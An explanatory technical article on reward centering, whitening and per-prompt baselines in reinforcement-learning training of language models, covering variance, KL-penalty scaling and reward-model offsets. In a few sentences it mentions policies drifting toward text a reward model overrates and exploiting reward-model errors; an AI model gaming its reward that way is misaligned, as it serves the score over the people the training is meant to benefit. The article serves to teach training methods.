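# Reward centering, whitening and per-prompt baselines in policy-gradient training of language models

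## How a reward score changes a language model during training

Reward normalization shifts and rescales reward scores before a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses them to update a model. In this kind of training, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and a gradient step makes high-scoring responses more probable. Before that step, most recipes subtract an average from the scores, and many then divide by a standard deviation, which they compute over a whole batch of prompts or over the responses to a single prompt.

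Subtracting a suitable number from the reward score makes the gradient less noisy without changing the training objective. Dividing the score can change the objective, because it can give some prompts more weight than others. Both effects follow from the formula that turns a score into a change in the model's parameters.

### The policy and its reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its sampled tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy.

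The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that a response receives, usually from a reward model or an automatic check. A reward model is a second network that developers train on judgments by people or other AI systems about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Its scores are real numbers with no natural zero, because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The same algorithms work with both kinds of reward, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of a course on post-training. However, an automatic check gives rewards in a fixed range, while a reward model may score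 every response to one prompt near 6 and every response to another near −2.

### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward. For a single prompt this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and the full objective averages it over prompts. The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list, so the training program has to estimate the gradient from samples. Differentiating the sum directly gives $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, which does not help yet, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution and nobody can sample from it. The way out is an identity from the chain rule for logarithms:

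$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Substituting it puts $\pi_\theta$ back in front of each term, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the policy itself generates:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

To estimate the policy gradient, the training program samples some responses, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability by backpropagation, multiplies each gradient by the response's reward and averages the results. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy-gradient algorithm, does only this. Because this method never differentiates the reward, the reward can come from either a neural network or a program that outputs 0 or 1.

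The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the response has a single score, the same number multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability, regardless of how much that token contributed to the score.

The reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so its level and scale matter. A positive reward moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. With raw scores, the update pushes up a mediocre response that scores 5 only slightly less than a good response that scores 7. If every score for a prompt is negative, it pushes down even the best response. Averaged over many samples, the updates still favor higher-scoring responses, because probabilities must sum to one and the responses with the stronger upward push take probability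 from the others, but this may not happen in a small sample.

### Why subtracting a baseline adds no bias

The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward before it multiplies the gradient. The shifted reward $r(x,y) - b$ is then an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better the response did than some standard of comparison. The subtraction adds the term $-\,\mathbb{E}[\,b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ to the expected gradient. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, it comes outside the sum, and

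$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The expected gradient is the same whether the baseline is zero, a constant for the whole run, or a different number for each prompt. Liu and colleagues prove this for each token, and their proof also allows the baseline to depend on the tokens before it, but not on the token itself.

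Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of the opposite sign, so it cannot change the expected gradient either. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from. An average that includes that response's own reward breaks this condition, so its effect on the expected gradient has to be checked separately.

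### How a baseline reduces noise

A tiny policy shows the size of the effect. Suppose that it has one parameter $\theta$ and can give only two responses, with probabilities $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $1-p$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the first response and $-p$ for the second. Let $p$ be one half, so that the derivatives are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and let the first response score 11 and the second 9. The estimate from a single sample is then:

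| Baseline | Estimate from the response scoring 11 | Estimate from the response scoring 9 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean is 0.5 in every row, consistent with the proof. With no baseline, a single estimate has a standard deviation of 5, ten times the mean, and the program would have to average 100 samples to reduce the standard deviation to 0.5. With a baseline of 10, one sample gives the exact answer. The estimates in the first row are noisy because the scores are far from zero. Scores of 1 and −1 would have the same gap between them and need no baseline.

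Real policies never reach zero variance, but the arithmetic carries over. Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The variance of the estimate is a quadratic function of $b$, with its minimum at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) has the exact price of using anything else: a baseline $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. In the table, $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]$ is 0.25 and $b^*$ is 10, so a baseline of zero costs $0.25 \times 100 = 25$.

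The best baseline can therefore differ noticeably from the average reward. Suppose the same policy has learned to give the better response 90% of the time. Its average reward is now 10.8, but $b^*$ is 9.2, because the rare bad response has a much larger gradient. Using the average reward as the baseline still removes most of the variance, reducing it from about 7.6 with no baseline to about 0.23.

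Computing $b^*$ requires a separate gradient norm for every sampled response, which *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) calls impractical for language models. That paper simplifies the formula by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. A response's squared gradient norm then grows with its length, and the baseline becomes an average of rewards weighted by response length. *KL for a KL* (2026) notes that the usual choice in practice is simpler still. It is the value function, the expected reward from a given point onward.

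The true expected reward is unknown, so training programs estimate it from a network's prediction or from other samples, and error in the estimate contributes to the gradient's variance. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), which combines a value model with a small number of sampled responses, bounds that variance by the baseline's mean squared error. A baseline estimated from very few samples can be noisy even when it is unbiased.

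### What multiplying every reward by a constant does

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the gradient by $c$ without changing its direction. In plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $c$, so rewards ten times as large produce steps ten times as long.

Most language-model training uses the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Multiplying the gradients by a constant factor scales both quantities equally, so the factor cancels. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in designing a scheme of token weights. The cancellation fails when gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, is active, because larger rewards produce gradients that exceed the limit more often. It also fails when gradients are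 so small that the safety constant in Adam's denominator dominates, and for a while after the factor changes mid-run, because Adam's running averages still reflect the old scale.

This all applies when every prompt has the same constant factor. If the factor differs between prompts, no optimizer can cancel it, because prompts with a larger factor contribute more to the summed gradient, which generally changes its direction.

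### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Even a single shared constant matters when the objective contains a second term. In training with a reward model it usually does. The reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it learned from, and a policy under pressure to raise its score can drift toward text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

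$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts probability on responses that are improbable under the reference. The objective becomes expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and $\beta$ is the KL weight.

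Now divide the rewards by $s$ and use a KL weight $b$ (here a weight, no longer a baseline). The objective is

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[r] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{s}\Big( \mathbb{E}[r] - b\,s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} \Big).$$

Multiplying the whole objective by $1/s$ does not move its maximum, so dividing rewards by $s$ with KL weight $b$ has the same optimum as leaving them raw with KL weight $b \times s$. If a developer rescales rewards from a standard deviation of 5 to 1 without changing the KL weight, the penalty becomes five times as strong relative to the rewards.

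The size of the change is visible in the optimal policy itself, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, sets out. To obtain it, multiply each response's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The odds between any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ are then

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

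If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their scores differ by two points, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. Dividing the scores by ten reduces this ratio to $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 restores it to 7.4. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the ratio, because the constant cancels in the difference between the two rewards.

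In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) simulated the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty on a task small enough for exact gradients. They mainly study training on responses that a model produces with the help of hints, which can act like multiplying the reward. They varied the multiplier from 1/16 to 64 while holding the nominal KL weight fixed. With multipliers above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, although the rescaled objective kept rising and the raw reward ended higher. With multipliers below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward. They point out that changing the learning rate can't fix this, because it scales the reward and KL terms equally. Experiments on real models show the same trade-off when developers change the KL weight directly. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023),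 a looser penalty led to higher reward and a larger departure from the original policy.

The effect of rescaling the reward depends on whether the program subtracts the KL penalty before or after rescaling. Some programs include the penalty in each token's reward before normalizing. Dividing this combined reward scales both parts equally, so their relative weight stays the same. If the program divides the reward first and then subtracts the penalty, their relative weight changes. In that case, dividing each prompt's scores by that prompt's own spread gives every prompt its own effective KL weight.

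The weight $\beta$ need not be fixed either. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ when the policy had drifted too far and lower it when the policy had stayed too close. The controller could change $\beta$ by at most 2% per update. Given time, it should offset most of the effect of a change in reward scale, because it keeps adjusting $\beta$ until the divergence is back on target. Later practice returned to a small fixed $\beta$, which does not offset such a change.

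Many recipes with verifiable rewards have no KL term. Liu and colleagues drop it, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves and that doing without a reference policy saves memory and computation. The 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models also omit it. Lambert and collaborators tried a small penalty when training agents to work in a computer terminal and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero. Without the penalty, multiplying all rewards by a single constant again only changes the step size.

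### PPO in outline

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm from which most of the later methods descend. It adds two things to the policy gradient. One is a learned value function, a network that predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its predictions act as a baseline for each token. The other is clipping, which lets the program take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses without moving too far. For each token PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and maximizes

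$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The cut-off depends on the sign of the advantage and not on its size, so rescaling rewards does not move it. The batch-generating policy changes with every new batch and is a different thing from the frozen reference policy in the KL penalty. Training a value network for a large language model is costly, which is why many developers now prefer to estimate the baseline from several responses to the same prompt, as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does.

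### Two prompts with the same pattern of scores

Suppose that a reward model scores four sampled responses to each of two prompts:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Prompt B | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |

In both rows, one response scores highest, two tie in the middle and one scores lowest. Multiplying A's scores by 0.1 and subtracting 2.7 gives B's scores.

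It is hard to tell from the numbers alone whether those two differences mean anything. B's lower level might reflect worse answers, or it might be an accident of how the reward model was trained. B's narrower spread might mean that its four responses are nearly equal in quality, in which case training has little to gain from distinguishing them. It might also mean that the reward model compresses its scores on prompts like B, and that response 1 is better than response 4 by as much as it is for A. Normalizing rewards with the same shift and scale for all prompts preserves both the gap in level and the ratio of the spreads. A baseline for each prompt removes the gap in level but keeps the ratio of the spreads, and GRPO removes both differences.

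## The arbitrary offset that each prompt carries in a preference-trained reward model

In the example above, prompt A's four scores average 6 and prompt B's average −2.1. If the reward model learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, its training objective does not determine that gap of about eight points. Raising or lowering all of B's scores by the same amount would fit the training data equally well.

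### What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Most preference-trained reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives each contestant a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training loss by writing each strength as $e^{r}$. The probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

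$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training maximizes the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over pairs in which the judge preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. Adding a number $C(x)$, the prompt offset, to the score of every response to prompt $x$ doesn't change the likelihood, because $C(x)$ cancels in each difference. This holds for every choice of $C$, including one that takes an unrelated value on each prompt.

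The difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt determines how often a judge is predicted to prefer the higher-scoring one. For prompt A, response 1 leads response 4 by two points, which gives a predicted rate of 88%. For prompt B, the lead is 0.2 points and the predicted rate is 55%. Doubling the scores would change these predictions, but adding 100 to all of them would not.

Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the offset depends on the network's initial weights and the updates that fit the reward differences. Rewards from an automatic check have no arbitrary offset. Neither do reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Adding five points to every predicted rating would make those predictions wrong.

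### Where the offset cancels and where it does damage

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities, as shown above. They also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, because the offset cancels from the odds between any two responses, as noted earlier. It affects only the sum that rescales the policy's probabilities to one,

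$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which it multiplies by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$.

Their algorithm, DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it fixes the offset by convention, treating $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Because the policy's probabilities sum to one, $Z(x)$ always equals one for such a reward. Exactly one member of each equivalence class has this property, and subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any other member produces it. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference policy gives each of the four responses to A, and each of the four to B, a probability of one quarter. Then $\beta \log Z(x)$ is 6.24 for A and −2.10 for B. Subtracting it changes A's scores to 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 and −1.24, and B's to roughly 0.10, 0.00, 0.00 and −0.10. This brings the two prompts to the same level without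 changing the spread of either prompt's scores.

The offset doesn't change the optimum. It also doesn't change the average direction of an unclipped update, because a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But it can make the gradient noisier. Rafailov and colleagues note that the policy gradient can have high variance without the normalizing term, and that a learned value function can replace this term but may be hard to optimize.

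Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) object to PPO on this ground in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. Two reward models with the same information about preferences can lead PPO to different policies, because its value function has to learn each prompt's reward level as well as the differences between responses. If the value network initially predicts 0 for prompt A, all four advantages are positive, and PPO raises the probability of the worst response along with that of the best. Because the offset has flipped the sign of the worst response's advantage, clipping lets its probability ratio rise to the same upper limit as the best response's.

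A prompt's offset is evidently hard to predict from the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used a linear model to predict a prompt's mean score from an embedding of the prompt. On prompts it had not seen, the linear model explained only 7% to 31% of the variance for six reward models. A value network should do better because it is much larger and trains on far more data.

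Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling two responses per prompt. Before clipping and corrections for stale samples, the gradient estimate for one pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

Here $C(x)$ cancels within every pair, without averaging over many responses. They report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO or DPO. But their method also drops the value network and treats a whole response as one action, so the gain can't be credited solely to cancelling the offset.

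The offset also causes problems when a program pools scores from different prompts. The eight scores for A and B have a standard deviation of 4.1, nearly all of it due to the difference between the two prompts' average scores. Subtracting each prompt's mean reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. Dividing by 4.1 instead of 0.5 makes the gradient step about one eighth as large, even though the information about which responses are better is the same.

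### Pulling each pair's scores toward zero

Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the offset while combining several reward models into an ensemble. They hoped that a policy would find it harder to exploit the errors of five models than of one. Some of their ways of combining scores, such as the median and the minimum, compare the models' scores directly, and those comparisons are meaningless if each model has its own offset. A made-up case with three models shows why:

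| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −4 | −5 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | −4 | −5 |

Two of the three models score response 1 higher, but the median is higher for response 2 because model 2's scores are in the middle for both responses. The minimum is model 3's score in both cases. Centering each model's scores first gives medians of 0.5 and −0.5, which agree with the majority. A plain average doesn't have this problem, since the offsets add the same amount to both responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction for weighted averages of AI judges, where only an error that varies with the response can change which candidate wins within a prompt.

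The remedy of Eisenstein and colleagues is to penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. Their printed formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximizes, which would drive the sums away from zero. Their stated aim requires a minus sign:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{reg}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big],$$

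with $\eta$ a small positive number. To see what this does, write the two scores as $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$. The likelihood depends only on the difference $d$ and the penalty, which equals $4m^2$, only on the midpoint $m$. With one pair per prompt, a sufficiently flexible model can therefore set every midpoint to zero without giving up any fit to the preferences. If a prompt has several pairs, there is a small cost. Take three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that judges compared the first with the second and the second with the third. The midpoints are 1.5 and 0.5, and no single shift brings both to zero. The penalty then squeezes the differences a little, which is a reason to keep $\eta$ small.

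With the penalty, a score of zero means roughly "as good as the average response in this prompt's training pairs." The penalty doesn't recover absolute quality, because a prompt whose responses were all terrible is centered at the same level as one whose responses were all excellent. A baseline is still needed, since the policy's responses should score above zero on average as it improves, and by different amounts on different prompts.

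*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term in training a reward model that helps choose which pairs of responses to send to an annotator. The reward model is a set of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the standard deviation of the networks' scores is used as a measure of uncertainty. If the networks' scores drifted apart in level, the drift would inflate that measure. The formula in this paper is a loss to minimize, so the plus sign is correct.

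Another way to determine the offset is to have judges compare responses to different prompts. The likelihood then contains $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$, and enough such comparisons determine all the offsets up to one constant for the whole dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt and argue on theoretical grounds for comparing across prompts. They also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but a policy gradient multiplies each update by the size of the score difference, so that size matters too.

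### Subtracting the score of stored responses

The offset can also come off after the reward model is finished. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample $k$ responses to each training prompt from the base model, meaning the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning. They score these responses once and store the results. During PPO, the reward for a new response is

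$$r_{\text{contrast}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{base}}).$$

Both terms contain $C(x)$, so it cancels exactly. The stored mean is a valid baseline because it is fixed before the policy samples $y$. The difference rewards the policy for improving on the base model.

They compared the method with ordinary PPO on Llama 7B. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses, and human annotators decided the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The contrastive version won 48% to 29.5% on helpfulness prompts (another of the paper's tables has 58% to 35%), 32.4% to 14.7% on harmlessness prompts, 59% to 31% on summaries and 36.7% to 30.6% on a safety dataset. Most of these figures come from about 100 prompts each. Two public reward models trained on the same preference dataset also judged the responses, but their margins were very different. On the safety dataset, the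 contrastive version won 51.8% of the time under one and 76.3% under the other. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was 6.90 against 6.88 for PPO. The average success rate of jailbreak attacks fell more clearly, from 11.6% to 4.3%.

More stored responses helped on the helpfulness prompts, where the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 percentage points with one response to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. The harmlessness prompts showed no steady trend (15.7, 11.7 and 17.7). Some benefit is expected, because the mean score of $k$ stored responses differs from the base model's true average by a sampling error of about $s/\sqrt{k}$, where $s$ is the spread of scores for that prompt. Because the program reuses the same stored responses throughout training, this error is a fixed offset, and it is smaller than the original offset if $k$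 is large enough.

Shen and colleagues go further. For a 0-or-1 reward with random errors, they derive that the expected contrastive reward shrinks as the error rates grow, and conclude that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But errors already shrink the difference in expected raw reward between good and bad responses. If the reward model wrongly gives a 1 with probability $c_0$ and wrongly gives a 0 with probability $c_1$, this difference is $1 - c_0 - c_1$ both before and after the subtraction.

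The design also rescales the rewards, which probably matters more. Subtracting the baseline makes the rewards smaller, so Shen and colleagues multiply them by the ratio of the running mean of the raw reward to the running mean of the contrastive reward. They first tried dividing by a running standard deviation, but it kept growing during training and shrank the rewards. At the start of training the policy is the base model, so the contrastive reward averages about zero and the ratio can be enormous or negative. The ratio also depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which is arbitrary. Their objective does not rescale the KL penalty, so a larger ratio weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Their method therefore differs from PPO in both its baseline and its effective KL weight, and some of the improvement may come from the KL weight.

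They also report that the method improved most on "challenging" prompts, those for which the base model's stored responses scored low. With a reward model trained on pairs, a low average score might equally indicate a low offset, so calling these prompts challenging assumes that the low scores come from difficulty.

Later work uses different reference points. In 2025 Chaojie Wang and colleagues learned an offset for the prompt template during RLHF and subtracted it before updating the policy. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) replaces the score with the probability that a response beats a stored reference answer. This removes the offset but also changes the objective, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, increasing a response's lead from 0 to 1 raises its win probability by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 3. The paper also points out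 that a value network given the reference answer has information the policy lacks, while one without it can't fully predict a reward that depends on that answer. The most common successor is simpler. It samples a group of responses during training and subtracts their mean score. This also removes the offset exactly, as *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) shows for scores of partly finished coding attempts.

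### Does a prompt's average score carry information?

All these remedies discard the level of a prompt's scores. This is consistent with the loss, which does not determine the level, but the level could still be informative. The same network scores every prompt, so what it learned from comparing answers to the same prompt, such as favoring answers that do what was asked, may also raise the scores of a prompt whose answers are all good.

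Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the selection of training data, where it matters most. Keeping the best 30% of a large pool of responses to many prompts requires comparing scores across prompts. Their main pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, taken from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They ranked the pool by the scores of six reward models, kept the top 454 responses, and looked up the human ratings. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This subtraction is nearly the contrastive reward, and it doesn't change the ranking within any prompt.

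Centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Sets selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, so centering lost between about a seventh and three quarters of the benefit of using a reward model. It replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The responses it added averaged 2.65 to 2.92, and those it removed averaged 3.15 to 3.31.

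In the two-prompt example, keeping the best two of the eight responses by raw score keeps two responses to A. After centering, A's best response scores 1, B's best scores 0.1 and A's next-best responses score 0, so one response to each prompt is kept. That selection is worse if A's answers really are better. In the experiment, centering likewise kept fewer responses to prompts with highly rated responses and more to prompts with poor ones.

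Three of the six reward models were trained on pairs and three on ratings. Centering lowered the quality of selections by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points for the pair-trained models, and by 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15 points for the others. One might expect centering to hurt the pair-trained models less, because their training loss leaves the reward level undetermined. The models differ in many other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a pair-trained model's offset is only noise. Centering also lowered the quality of selections by two proprietary judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and by all six reward models on a test of whether responses follow explicit instructions. On a summarization dataset, it lowered quality for five of the six, though one of those drops was within the margin of error.

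A training experiment gives more direct evidence. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the error in the predicted rating of response $j$, and let $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ be the mean prediction and the mean human rating. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first part concerns differences within a prompt, and the second concerns the prompt's mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with both parts, with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and without the second part. They used two model sizes and five random seeds for each condition. At the larger size, models trained with the correct means selected data that people had rated 0.11 points higher than the data selected with shuffled means, and 0.12 points higher than the data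 selected with no means. The gaps were similar at the smaller size, and their sign was the same for every seed. The models trained without means were slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3% at the larger size) but selected worse data.

A model's level is only partly signal, however. On HelpSteer, between 45% and 65% of the variance in model scores lay between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. On the related dataset HelpSteer2, the share was 34% to 64% for the six main reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Most reward models also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts on HelpSteer2, although people rated those responses about the same. The reference means reflect both the offset and how well two small models handle each prompt. Subtracting them can therefore remove real differences in quality, so the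 loss from centering does not cleanly measure how much information the offset holds.

Training on absolute feedback should make reward levels more comparable across prompts. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model to predict user satisfaction on a single scale for all prompts, and reports that its scores separate good from bad responses across prompts better than those of conventional reward models. In the Poolwise test, its model selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, which is within the range of the six other models, including those trained on pairs.

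It is also unclear how much a model benefits from training on better-selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on data chosen by raw and by centered scores and found no difference between the results. The experiment had little chance of detecting one, since both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from.

### Why selection and policy gradients need different things

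These points don't count against subtracting a prompt's mean reward inside a policy gradient. If prompt A's answers are better than prompt B's, someone selecting data can keep more of A and less of B, but a policy has to answer both. Its probabilities sum to one for each prompt separately, so it can make one response to B more probable only by making other responses to B less probable. A number added to the scores of all of B's responses therefore doesn't favor any of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list other uses of scores that such a shift doesn't affect, such as picking the best of several responses to one prompt or comparing two policies on identical prompts. The shift does affect a rule that keeps the top fraction of a pool of responses to different prompts or accepts everything above a fixed threshold.

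Reinforcement learning programs sometimes compare scores with a fixed threshold. A program might drop prompts whose average score is too low, or add only responses above a certain score to a store of good examples. These steps should use scores from before the baseline subtraction, and they are only as reliable as the absolute level of the reward model's scores.

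## The view that all prompts should share one scale

The simplest way to normalize rewards is to subtract one number from every score and divide by another, whatever the prompt. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it first trained language models on rewards learned from human preferences, and the method was proposed again in 2025 as an alternative to GRPO. A shared shift and divisor control the overall size of the rewards, but each prompt's arbitrary offset remains unless a separate step removes it.

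### A gain and a bias for the whole reward model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. To keep the scale of the reward scores consistent across training, they adjusted the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's responses to the training prompts. This mattered most when they collected human labels during a run, because they then retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer. Without the adjustment, each retraining could have changed the spread of the scores, and therefore the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

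Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed reproduction of OpenAI's code, sets out the procedure. The program multiplies each score by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$. It starts with $g=1$ and $b=0$, scores a sample of responses, measures their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then sets

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -g\mu.$$

It does this once before training the reward model and once after. For the eight scores of prompts A and B, $\mu$ is 1.95 and $\sigma$ is about 4.08, so $g$ is 0.245 and $b$ is −0.478. The sampled responses always come from the original model, so a score of 0 means "as good as the average response before training," and the policy's average score should rise above 0 during training. A single bias can set the expected reward to zero only on average over prompts, although Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier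 work as doing so "for all $x$."

Dividing by $\sigma$ also discards information about the reward model's reliability. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels produces small score differences because it can't predict the judges' preferences well. Normalization scales its scores to the same overall spread as a reliable model's, which gives them the same weight against the KL penalty.

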